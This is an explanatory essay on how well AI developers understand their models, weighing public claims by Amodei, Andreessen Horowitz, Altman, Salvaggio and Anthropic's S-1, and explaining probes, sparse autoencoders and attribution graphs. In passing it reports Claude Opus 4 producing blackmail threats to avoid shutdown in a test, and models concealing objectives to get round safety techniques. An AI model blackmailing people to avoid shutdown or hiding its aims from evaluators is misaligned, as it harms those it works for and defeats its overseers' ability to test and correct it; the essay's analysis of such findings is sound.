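# Calibrating public claims about how well AI developers understand their models

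## What it means to understand an AI model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do software agents that write code or operate a computer for a user. Developers, investors and critics often disagree in public about how well anybody understands the models. Some people claim that developers have no idea how their own products work, and others that the problem is more or less solved. Part of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from the word "understand", because a person can understand one thing about a model and not another, or understand it well enough for one purpose but not for another.

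### How training produces a model

Ordinary software does what it does because programmers wrote the code for it line by line. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver. A programmer wrote the code for that feature, and someone can find it. The developers of a language model write a training procedure that produces the model, and nobody writes lines of code for each thing the model does.

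They start with a neural network, a large arrangement of small calculating units in layers. Each unit takes the numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ that arrive from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where b is one more adjustable number. That is nearly all a unit does. At the start the weights are usually random, and the output is gibberish. The training program then feeds the network a piece of text, has it predict the next fragment, measures how far off the prediction was, and works out for every weight whether a slight increase would have made the error larger or smaller. Each weight moves a little in the helpful direction. Then the same again, over billions or trillions of examples.

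The pre-training stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. It produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers train this model further on selected examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that a checker can confirm, such as a correct sum. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Finally, they build the model into a system with features such as a chat window, web access and filters. In this sense, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The difference matters when judging a claim because a system can block a request that the model inside it would have carried out.

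A developer chooses a model's architecture (the plan of the network), the broad type of training data and the training algorithm. It has the exact value of every weight and can record every number the network computes on the way to an answer. But none of this explains why the model gave that answer rather than another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Amodei compares developing a model to growing a plant. The gardener picks the species, the trellis and the water, which roughly determine where the plant grows, but nobody can predict its exact shape.

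Researchers can have every weight of a network without understanding how it works, even when the network is very small. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network used Fourier transforms, in effect turning each number into an angle and adding the angles around a circle, whereas a person might add the numbers in the ordinary way, with carries. Researchers worked out the network's method only in retrospect, although they had all the weights from the start.

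### Three objects and three grades

A claim to understand a model can be about at least three things: its internals, its capabilities or its failure modes. The internals are the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes from the weights as it processes an input. Interpretability is the research that explains a model's behaviour by studying its internals. Capabilities are what the model can do when someone prompts it well, gives it the right tools and gets it to try. Failure modes are the recurring ways it behaves wrongly, whether from error or from unwanted aims.

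Most knowledge of AI models' capabilities and failure modes comes from evaluations, which are tests that measure a model's capabilities or behaviour from its outputs, without needing to examine its internals. Developers publish the results in a system card, a report released with the model that covers its tests, risks and safeguards. Performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world, a well-known weakness that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". A system card can run to hundreds of pages and still contain much more about how a model behaved in tests than about how it will behave after release.

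That is a difference in how well one understands, whatever the object. The lowest grade is describing behaviour that somebody has already observed. A higher one is predicting behaviour in new conditions. The highest is explaining behaviour well enough to change it on purpose, and to get the change one intended. Take an imaginary model that answers legal questions and now and then invents a court case. Claims about it might run like this:

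| | Describing | Predicting | Explaining well enough to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internals | A certain pattern of activations accompanies the invented cases. | The same pattern will accompany invented references in medicine, where nobody has looked yet. | The pattern causes the inventions, so suppressing it will stop them. |
| Capabilities | The model solved 80 of 100 problems in contract law. | It will do about as well in tax law. | It loses track of dates, and practice with timelines will cure that. |
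| Failure modes | It invented a case in 3 of 100 answers. | It will invent more of them when the question concerns an obscure court. | Training rewarded answers that looked complete, and a different reward will end the habit. |

Each of the nine needs its own evidence. The developer could be quite sure that there were 3 invented cases in 100 answers without knowing which activations go with them. It could also find the pattern of activations and still not be able to predict how often the model will invent a case next month.

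Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Description alone does not meet this definition. A developer who forecasts next month's failures by extrapolating from last month's does not meet it either, because the forecast uses no knowledge of mechanisms. The definition is reasonable for a science of model internals, but it is probably too strict for public claims, where a forecast with a good record is useful however it was made.

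### Aspirin, or how the grades come apart

Medicine gives some reason to doubt that each higher grade of understanding includes the lower ones, so that anyone who can explain something can also predict it.

Aspirin tablets went on sale in 1900, and people took them for pain, fever and inflammation for decades before anyone knew how they worked. According to *Aspirin* (Cadavid, 2017), the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that the drug suppresses the body's production of prostaglandins, which take part in inflammation. Until then, doctors could describe what aspirin did and predict fairly well that it would do the same for the next patient, but they could not explain why. Vane's finding was only part of the explanation. Later studies traced the drug's effect on clotting to an enzyme in blood platelets, and later still two researchers found that aspirin also triggers the production of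 lipoxins, which help end inflammation.

Knowing a mechanism did help, at least at first. Doctors had known since the 1930s that long use of aspirin-like drugs harms the stomach. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (El-Malah, Gineinah and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers discovered that the enzyme these drugs block has two forms. COX-1 seemed to protect the stomach and COX-2 seemed to drive inflammation, so a drug that blocked only COX-2 should relieve pain without harming the stomach. Companies designed drugs to do this. In a trial with 8,076 arthritis patients, one of them, rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, roughly halved serious stomach damage compared with an older drug, naproxen.

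The patients on rofecoxib also had more heart attacks, which nobody had expected. The trial had no placebo group, and the investigators suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart, as aspirin does. That was a good guess given how they understood the mechanism. Then another trial, testing whether rofecoxib prevents polyps, found a higher risk of heart attack and stroke, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. Researchers had understood the mechanism well enough to change one effect deliberately but not to predict another, and that same understanding had led to a reassuring interpretation of the first heart attack results.

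The comparison between aspirin and AI models is limited because developers have less time to learn how each model behaves. Patients took the same molecule for seventy years, whereas developers replace their models every few months and each time have to rebuild much of the kind of experience that made aspirin predictable.

### What philosophers mean by opacity

Before language models became famous, philosophers of science were arguing about computations that nobody can follow, mostly climate simulations. Paul Humphreys called a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that is relevant to knowing its result. Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time, so a process can become much less opaque to the same people, as the clock-face network did to its makers.

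Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. A person can have any of these without the others. For instance, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried high into the atmosphere by a balloon and corrupt its data, and reading the code would not reveal this.

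Creel points out that someone with a network's weights and an input could trace the response of every neuron and so arrive at the output. They would still not know why the network got the answer right, or how much each neuron contributed. Humphreys had suggested that a process would become transparent if somebody slowed it down enough for a human to examine each step. Creel replies that for a large program the examination might take longer than a lifetime, and that even a person who finished it might not see how the steps work together to produce the result.

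Creel also notes that a machine-learning system contains two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the network learns. Developers wrote the first and know it thoroughly, but they lack knowledge of the second. Two people can therefore disagree about whether "the algorithm" is known and both be right, if each means a different one.

People also confuse understanding how a model works with using the model to understand something else, a distinction Sullivan draws in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. The economist Thomas Schelling simulated a neighbourhood with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest free square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are its own kind, and after enough moves the board ends up segregated. The simulation is easy to understand, but knowing whether real cities segregate for the same reason requires evidence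 linking the simulation to real cities. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

Deep Patient, a neural network that predicts diseases from medical records, is a harder case. One of its makers, Joel Dudley, said of such models that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Sullivan argues that the makers know the training process well enough to build the network and improve it on purpose, so it is not a black box at the highest level, although they cannot follow its low-level workings. In Sullivan's view, what keeps doctors from learning about schizophrenia with the network's help is mainly a lack of evidence that its patterns reflect real differences between patients rather than quirks of the records. Other philosophers have objected that this holds only for a weak sense of understanding, and that explaining a disease with a model does require some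 grasp of the model. Sullivan accepts that hidden workings can prevent people from understanding the model itself, which is what the public quarrel is about. The distinction still matters there, because the fact that a model helps biologists understand a protein does not mean that anybody understands the model.

### Calibration, overclaims and underclaims

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often such statements turn out true. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Judging calibration requires many statements, but one can still ask whether the evidence supports a single statement. An overclaim asserts more understanding of a model than the evidence supports, and an underclaim asserts less.

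Suppose a developer runs fifty tests, sees no misbehaviour and announces that its model does not misbehave. A model that misbehaves one time in twenty would still pass fifty independent tests about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). The announcement is therefore an overclaim even if the model never misbehaves, because the developer did not have enough evidence to know that.

The word "underclaiming" comes from *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021), which uses it for statements that make language systems look less capable than they are. Bowman found researchers citing a 2017 result on how easily such systems broke down as though it described current ones, even though newer systems had halved the error rate by 2019. The researchers often meant well and wanted to counter hype, which can lead to reckless use. But someone who runs such a system and sees it work has little reason to trust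 an expert who calls it useless, and will then tend to ignore that expert's warnings about real harm. Claims about understanding are also more likely than claims about capability to go unchecked, because "We don't understand this" sounds modest and people seldom ask a modest speaker for evidence.

People who make public claims about understanding an AI model should specify which aspect of it they mean and what level of understanding they have in mind. "We understand it" and "nobody understands it" both leave listeners to guess. A developer that says "we understand it" may be thinking of the training procedure and extensive test results, and be right about both, while the public hears a promise about how the model will behave next year. A critic who says "nobody understands it" may mean that no one can explain most of the model's answers from its internals, but listeners may wrongly conclude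 that the developers cannot predict anything about it.

A qualifier can make a claim about understanding hard to dispute without making it informative. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the most advanced AI systems as black boxes that "even their developers cannot fully understand". Because of the word "fully", the same claim would be just as hard to dispute if made about aspirin, whose mechanisms researchers were still revisiting more than a century after the first tablets.

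## Working out what a public claim asserts

The first job with any claim about understanding is to restate it so that somebody could check it. Public statements rarely arrive in that condition. A chief executive on a stage does not stop to list the models a sentence covers, and whoever quotes the sentence a year later may leave off the date as well. Six questions recover most of what is missing:

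1. What is the speaker talking about: internals, capabilities, failure modes, or something else, such as the training procedure?
2. Which grade of understanding does the speaker claim or deny: describing, predicting, or explaining well enough to change?
3. Which models does the statement cover?
4. When did the speaker make it?
5. What evidence does the speaker offer?
6. What does the speaker gain if people believe it, and what could it cost in court if it is false?

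These questions are best answered for the most defensible reading that the statement's words allow in context. Refuting a careless phrase is easy but settles very little. The reading still has to keep the speaker's words, so if a claim comes out true only after the reader deletes its main verb, the original claim was false.

A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to look harder at the evidence, but people tend to misuse it as a substitute for evidence. A claim can be true or false whether or not the speaker stands to gain from it.

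### One sentence, question by question

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that outsiders are often surprised to hear that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". The statement is about the models' internals, though on its own it sounds like an admission of complete ignorance. A few lines later Amodei explains that when a model summarises a financial document, developers have no idea, "at a specific or precise level", why it chooses certain words over others or why it sometimes makes a mistake. Amodei exempts the training procedure, and in a footnote compares AI models to economies and snowflakes, which people understand in principle but not in detail.

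The claim's initial grade is explanation. Amodei then argues that because developers do not understand the mechanisms, they "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful actions that nobody intended. This second claim is about predicting failure modes, and it does not follow automatically from the first, as the history of aspirin shows. In another footnote, Amodei argues that AI is different because watching how a model behaves is an unreliable way to detect deceit, rather like asking suspected terrorists whether they are terrorists. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of deceit, but a much weaker reason to doubt forecasts of ordinary mistakes, such as invented court cases, which a model would make whether or not anyone was testing it.

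Amodei's claim covers modern generative AI in general, though most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models. The main figure concerns one of them, Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers had found more than 30 million features. A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case researchers had found about 3% at most. They had also traced a small number of circuits, which are groups of features that work together, but Amodei expects there are millions.

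This evidence supports the sentence about not understanding. It fits less well with a phrase near the end of the essay, where Amodei calls it unacceptable for humanity to be "totally ignorant of how they work". "They" refers to more powerful systems of the near future, but a hurried reader could think the phrase describes present systems. Read that way, it would be an underclaim, because researchers have already identified three per cent of the concepts and a handful of circuits.

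The date matters more here than in most fields, because a quotation can easily go out of date within a year. Amodei says that only a year before the essay, researchers could not trace a model's steps or identify millions of concepts inside one, and that by April 2025 they could do both. Somebody who uses the sentence in December 2026 to describe the present without newer evidence is making the mistake that Bowman found among researchers who cited outdated results.

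The speaker's interests also matter. In the essay, Amodei says that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, invites researchers to apply for jobs, and asks governments to control chip exports to China and make companies disclose their safety practices. Readers who accept that nobody understands the models have more reason to go along with all of this. The admission may therefore serve his interests, even though a company head who admits to not understanding the product seems to be speaking against interest, which normally makes a statement more believable. It also carried little legal risk, since the essay appeared on a personal website eighteen months before Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

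The claim is then roughly that in April 2025 nobody could use a large generative model's internals to explain why it produced the words it did, except in a few cases that researchers had traced by hand. This version is duller than the original, but somebody could show it to be wrong, and the evidence in the essay supports it.

Amodei's next sentence, which calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", holds up less well. Companies sold aspirin for some seventy years before Vane found out how it worked in the body. It is fair to reply that aspirin is a single molecule, and that people expect AI to take on far more, such as running a business. But in that case the new thing is how much people plan to entrust to the technology, and their ignorance of how it works is rather ordinary.

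### "Solved" and "resolved"

In a 2023 letter, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President that AI models were no longer black boxes, meaning systems whose workings nobody can see. The firm wrote, "Recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It later sent the same passage to a UK House of Lords committee inquiry in its *Written evidence on Large Language Models*. Martin Casado, one of the firm's general partners, told a US Senate forum on 6 December that advances by the industry "have now solved this problem" (Casado 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*).

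The sentence comes in the middle of a defence of open-source AI, and the defence seems to run as follows:

1. When anyone can read a program's code, a great many people search it for flaws, and they find and repair them quickly.
2. People can now read an AI model in much the same way, because recent advances have solved the black-box problem.
3. Therefore open AI models are safe, and "overbearing regulations" are unnecessary.

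Casado supports the point about code at some length, describing thousands or even millions of eyes poring over each line, but gives the point about models one sentence and no example. The argument needs more support there, because an open model's release is mainly a very long list of weights, and no number of volunteers will find a flaw by reading it. Even for the tiny clock-face network, researchers could not learn its method just by having all the weights.

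Under the six questions, the claim is about internals ("the reasoning behind their conclusions"), at the grade of explanation, for AI models in general, as of late 2023. It cites "recent advances" as evidence but names none. The strongest reading would be that researchers had made real progress and that open models help them make more. That is quite defensible. Outsiders can record every activation in an open model, whereas with a closed one they depend on what the developer lets them see. But Casado wrote "solved", and this reading requires dropping that word. By Amodei's account, researchers still could not trace a language model's steps in the spring of 2024, some months after the Senate forum.

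The people who do this research objected. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) collects some of their replies. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, thought it "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

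Casado, one of the people behind the claim, also acknowledged when pressed that it wasn't true. Yann LeCun (who led AI research at Meta), the economist Tyler Cowen, the programmer John Carmack and a dozen or so others had also signed the letter to the President. Carmack later said he "hadn't proofread" it and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody has written to either government to correct the record.

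Carmack's answer is useful for judging any joint letter. A signature usually means that the person supports the letter's main request, here that governments leave open-source AI alone. It is poor evidence that they would defend each sentence, or have read it. Famous signatories therefore add much less support to a technical claim than they appear to, and it is worth finding out who drafted the claim and on what grounds.

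Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in opposing licensing. Venture capital firms make their money from start-ups, and Casado's statement warns that licensing would let large incumbents push start-ups aside. The following year the firm successfully fought a California AI safety bill, in what *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024) calls a "winning crusade". This interest doesn't make the sentence false, but it does suggest why the sentence got through several rounds of drafting when any specialist would have struck it out.

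Yudkowsky and Soares also have interests. They wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for stopping the race to superhuman AI, and a foolish remark from the other side helps their case. But the admissions they report come from people who would have preferred the claim to be true. The heads of three competing AI companies, their fiercest critics and, in the end, the claim's own author all agreed that nobody had solved the black-box problem. Because these people want such different things, their agreement is better evidence than the word of any one of them.

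### The brain and the chess computer

Sam Altman of OpenAI, one of those three company heads, has also argued that the gap matters less than it seems. At a conference in Geneva in 2024, he pointed out that nobody understands a human brain "at a neuron-by-neuron level" either, yet we know people can follow rules, and we can ask them to explain why they think something.

Altman concedes the point about internals here and makes a claim about behaviour. On its strongest reading, the claim is that people can rely on something whose workings they can't follow if it has a good record and can explain itself. People already rely on surgeons and pilots on these terms. A good record is weaker grounds for trusting an AI, because human brains are built much alike and people have long experience of human behaviour, whereas a language model may be only a few weeks old. Altman also sells access to such models,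 so he has an interest in a standard of trust that doesn't require anyone to examine how they work.

Asking for explanations is the weaker half of the argument, as a case described by Yudkowsky and Soares shows. In 2024 people noticed that language models would answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, and users who asked for an explanation got further arguments for the wrong answer. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked instead at which activations in a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, were strongest as it answered. Some of these had previously been associated with text about the September 11 attacks, dates in general, or Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

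Yudkowsky and Soares choose a much harsher comparison. They answer "No" to the question of whether experts understand what goes on inside AIs. Their standard is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have said exactly what every number in it meant, because they had put every number there for a reason. Yudkowsky and Soares write that interpretability has achieved "not even one-thousandth" of that understanding. They say they did not calculate this figure but "stand by it anyway".

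The one-word answer, "No," is an underclaim if "understand" covers every grade and every object of understanding, because the Transluce researchers explained one error well enough to remove it. Yudkowsky, who was in the room, applauded. The answer is sound as a claim about explaining internals to an engineer's standard. Yudkowsky and Soares also guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth as far along as it would need to be to deal with the big problems in AI. The ends of that range differ by a factor of a hundred, and nobody has said how to measure either. "Very far from it" would have conveyed as much without looking like a measurement.

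Deep Blue is also an imperfect standard for understanding, because its engineers could explain the program thoroughly but were bad at predicting what it would do in a given position. They knew what every number meant, but predicting its moves would have required playing chess as well as it did. Doctors were in nearly the reverse position with aspirin. Someone deciding whether to let an AI model handle insurance claims may well care more about predicting what the model will do than about explaining how it works.

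Altman and the two critics, Yudkowsky and Soares, hardly disagree about the state of interpretability. Their conclusions differ mostly because they compare AI with different things. Altman compares it with something that people trust without understanding its parts, while Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with something whose parts people understood completely.

### When "we know" and "we don't know" are both true

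The opposite complaint is that talk of mystery is a kind of advertising. Salvaggio (2025) makes this complaint in *The Black Box Myth*, writing that "We know how LLMs work: they associate words in a vast vector space". (An LLM is a large language model, and a vector space represents words as lists of numbers, with related words close together.) Amodei writes that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", so one of the two writers appears to be badly wrong.

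The two statements can both be true. Without the troublesome verbs, Salvaggio's statement is that engineers can describe in outline the general type of calculation every language model performs. Amodei's is that nobody can explain in detail the particular mechanisms a model learned in training, so engineers cannot say which learned patterns led it to a given sentence. Both writers accept both points. Salvaggio grants that Amodei's sentence is accurate in its context, and says that the way specific correlations come out of the training data "remains opaque". Amodei explains in the essay how engineers set up the training.

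They disagree about how much one can explain by knowing only in outline how a model works. Salvaggio cites a test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 play an assistant at a fictional company. The model had access to emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In 84% of runs, it produced a blackmail threat. Salvaggio finds this unsurprising, since the testers had left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting shutdown, and its text continued in the direction the prompt suggested.

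That is a fair point about the headlines, many of which made a contrived test sound like a spontaneous plot. It is less convincing as proof that people know how the model works. Knowing that a model continues text in keeping with its prompt is not enough to predict the 84% figure, which Anthropic got by running the test, or to work out whether a small change to the emails would have made it 20%. Salvaggio wrote this account after the test, and explaining a known result is much easier than predicting it.

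Salvaggio's argument is stronger when it concerns design choices. Companies write the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything. They choose the training data and the criteria for judging it, and they may alter a user's text before the model receives it or the model's text before the user sees it. They know all of this and could publish it. For example, Elon Musk promised a "maximum truth-seeking AI", but Salvaggio writes that the chatbot Grok was a standard language model. Its distinctive character, he writes, came from a line of plain English in its system prompt that told it to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. People could learn why Grok talked as it did by reading the prompt, without any interpretability research.

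Loan decisions show how the two kinds of ignorance get mixed up. Amodei says that lenders cannot use AI models for some mortgage decisions because the law requires an explanation and nobody can see inside the model. Salvaggio recalls that when activists criticized black boxes in lending years ago, they wanted to know what data the banks were using and how the automated decisions were made. An applicant refused a loan today might reasonably want both an explanation of the model's inner workings and the information those activists sought. The lender could already provide the latter, so if it replies that AI is a black box, it is using a real scientific problem as an excuse for withholding that information.

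When a speaker says "we don't know", it helps to ask who "we" refers to. It can mean everyone, or only people outside the company.

Salvaggio also thinks that mystery is profitable. A product that its maker cannot control is shoddy unless customers find the lack of control awe-inspiring, and people who warn of doom profit from the same awe. If so, the agreement between AI companies and their critics is somewhat weaker evidence than it looked, because both gain from the same story. This does not weaken the concessions by Casado and Carmack, since neither stood to gain from a mystery.

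### What Anthropic tells investors

For nearly all of these statements, the speaker would face few consequences for being wrong. A company that sells shares to the public faces more, because investors can sue over a registration statement that contains a materially false statement or omits a material fact. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed a Form S-1, the registration statement that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires before a first public sale of shares. The SEC does not vouch for the contents, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the prospectus's "accuracy or adequacy".

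A company may be sued for failing to mention a danger, but it faces almost no penalty for mentioning one that never materialises, so lawyers list everything. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's list is long even by that standard. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing.

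A statement in such a document that something "may" or "could" happen is therefore weak evidence that the company expects it, while a statement that something has happened is strong evidence that it did, because a company has every reason not to invent embarrassing facts about itself. The table sorts some of Anthropic's disclosures in this way. They come from Mills, Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), and ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

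| Anthropic reports as fact | Anthropic warns of as possible |
|---|---|
| Its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. | Its ability to measure how aligned the models are "may decline as a result". |
| Its safeguards "are incomplete", and some have already failed to hold. | They may fail again, or not work as intended. |
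| Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. | Misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. |
| Four of its models got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. | More autonomous systems could do harm at scale with no human involved. |

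("Aligned" here means that a model's aims and conduct match what its developers intend.)

The warning about measurement is the most interesting of these for the question of understanding. Anthropic is telling investors that its understanding of failure modes could shrink as its models get better at hiding what the tests are looking for, whereas people tend to assume that understanding of a technology only grows. The warning applies even to the lowest grade of understanding, which is being able to describe what a model does wrong.

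In the filing, Anthropic says it found no evidence that the four models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This may well be right, but the strength of this finding depends on how well Anthropic can detect such evidence when it exists. Anthropic warns elsewhere in the filing that this ability may decline, so investors should read the two passages together.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered the models that the company had deployed by the summer of 2025. It concluded that the risk of those models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". It came with an internal review and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model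 2"* (2026), the company raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic's August and October statements about risk can both be true because they are about different systems. The word "low" in the August risk report applies to the models that Anthropic has now. The sentence about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the October S-1 concerns "sufficiently advanced AI systems" without appropriate safeguards, and strictly speaking it says only that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns about them. The two statements therefore do not show that Anthropic tells researchers one thing and investors another.

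These claims differ in how easily events could show them to be wrong. Events can count against a judgement of "very low", and within a year they had pushed it up a step, but no event could disprove a statement that some people are concerned. Amodei is more definite outside the filing. Nolan reports that he puts the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) mentions a warning from September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. A forecast with a deadline tests someone's understanding much better than a paragraph of "may" and "could", even though lawyers reviewed the paragraph and probably didn't review the forecast.

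The company was also selling shares. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders call Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization" and present the sale as a step towards reducing the dangers that the rest of the document lists. Readers have come away with opposite impressions of the filing. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by a writer who follows AI risk, finds that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot", mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as a routine matter. The filing is extraordinary compared with other companies' prospectuses, which is Mills's standard, but rather mild compared with what Anthropic's own chief executive says elsewhere, which is closer to Mowshowitz's.

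Anthropic filed the amended version of its S-1 on 2 November, a week after the original. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended version contains new text on AI safety, so anyone who quotes the S-1 on what the company understands should say which version they are quoting.

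## How much of a model's internals researchers can explain

Amodei's April 2025 figures implied that researchers had found at most 3% of the concepts in one of Anthropic's models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in another model have one main job that a person can name. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center responded that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

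These widely differing numbers are percentages of different things (concepts, neurons, workings), and researchers have never agreed on what would count as the whole. A percentage of a model's internals therefore means little without the method used to calculate it.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that somebody trains on a model's activations to detect one thing. Suppose a developer wants to know when users are asking for help with a crime. It collects a few thousand requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, runs each one through the model and records the activations at some layer, a list of numbers h. Then it fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

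score = w · h + b

comes out high for the harmful requests and low for the others. (The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.) The model itself doesn't change, and scoring a new request costs next to nothing.

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers made heavy use of probes to test whether a layer's activations contained information such as parts of speech or sentence length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a long survey of the field, describes this history and warns that the model may not use the information a probe finds in its activations.

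Probes have nevertheless become popular again. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert" to them, and called them simple, boring and effective. Their coverage is easy to state because each probe covers one question that somebody thought to ask. A developer with fifty good probes knows something about fifty things inside its model, but the probes give it no information about anything else.

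### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find a model's concepts without a list of what to look for. Researchers turned to them because they suspected that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, an idea called superposition. In a space with n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but many more can be nearly so. Concepts stored along these directions barely interfere if few are active at once. If concepts are stored this way, each neuron would take part in many unrelated ones and be hard to interpret on its own.

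The autoencoder is a second, separate network that researchers train on the first one's activations. It turns each activation h into a much longer list of non-negative numbers f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list. Training makes this total as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation, so the first term measures how far it is from the original. The second term penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. After training, each position in the long list is a candidate feature. A person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and writes a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

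Researchers used autoencoders to find the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that count doesn't show how much of the model the features explain. A better test is to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at one layer with the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Most papers reported the drop in performance on a scale that made it look small. Leo Gao of OpenAI basically agreed with Bushnaq, while Nanda thought the point seemed true but that the drop was hard to convert accurately into computing power.

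That estimate is two years old, and researchers have built several improved kinds of autoencoder since, but some problems persist. Barez and colleagues discuss features that never activate, duplicate other features, split into narrower ones, get absorbed by others, or change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. If two runs on the same model produce different lists of features, a developer can reasonably claim to have found a useful way of dividing up the model's activations, but claiming to have found the model's concepts would be too strong.

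### Attribution graphs

A list of features does not show how one feature leads to another. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic addressed this with attribution graphs, which trace the steps from a particular prompt to a particular answer. They first build a substitute model that replaces neurons with readable features. Then they run one prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and remove the weak links. A person groups and labels what remains. Finally, the researchers suppress or swap some features in the original model to check whether the answer changes as expected from the graph.

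In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had features for Texas between Dallas and Austin, so the model seemed to identify the state before the capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) reports that the graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Most of those prompts were short and chosen by the researchers, so the figure does not measure how much of the model they understood. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* acknowledges that even in the successful cases a graph captured only a fraction of the computation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of some tens of words. At that speed, it was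 impractical to analyze a whole model, or even one day of a coding agent's work.

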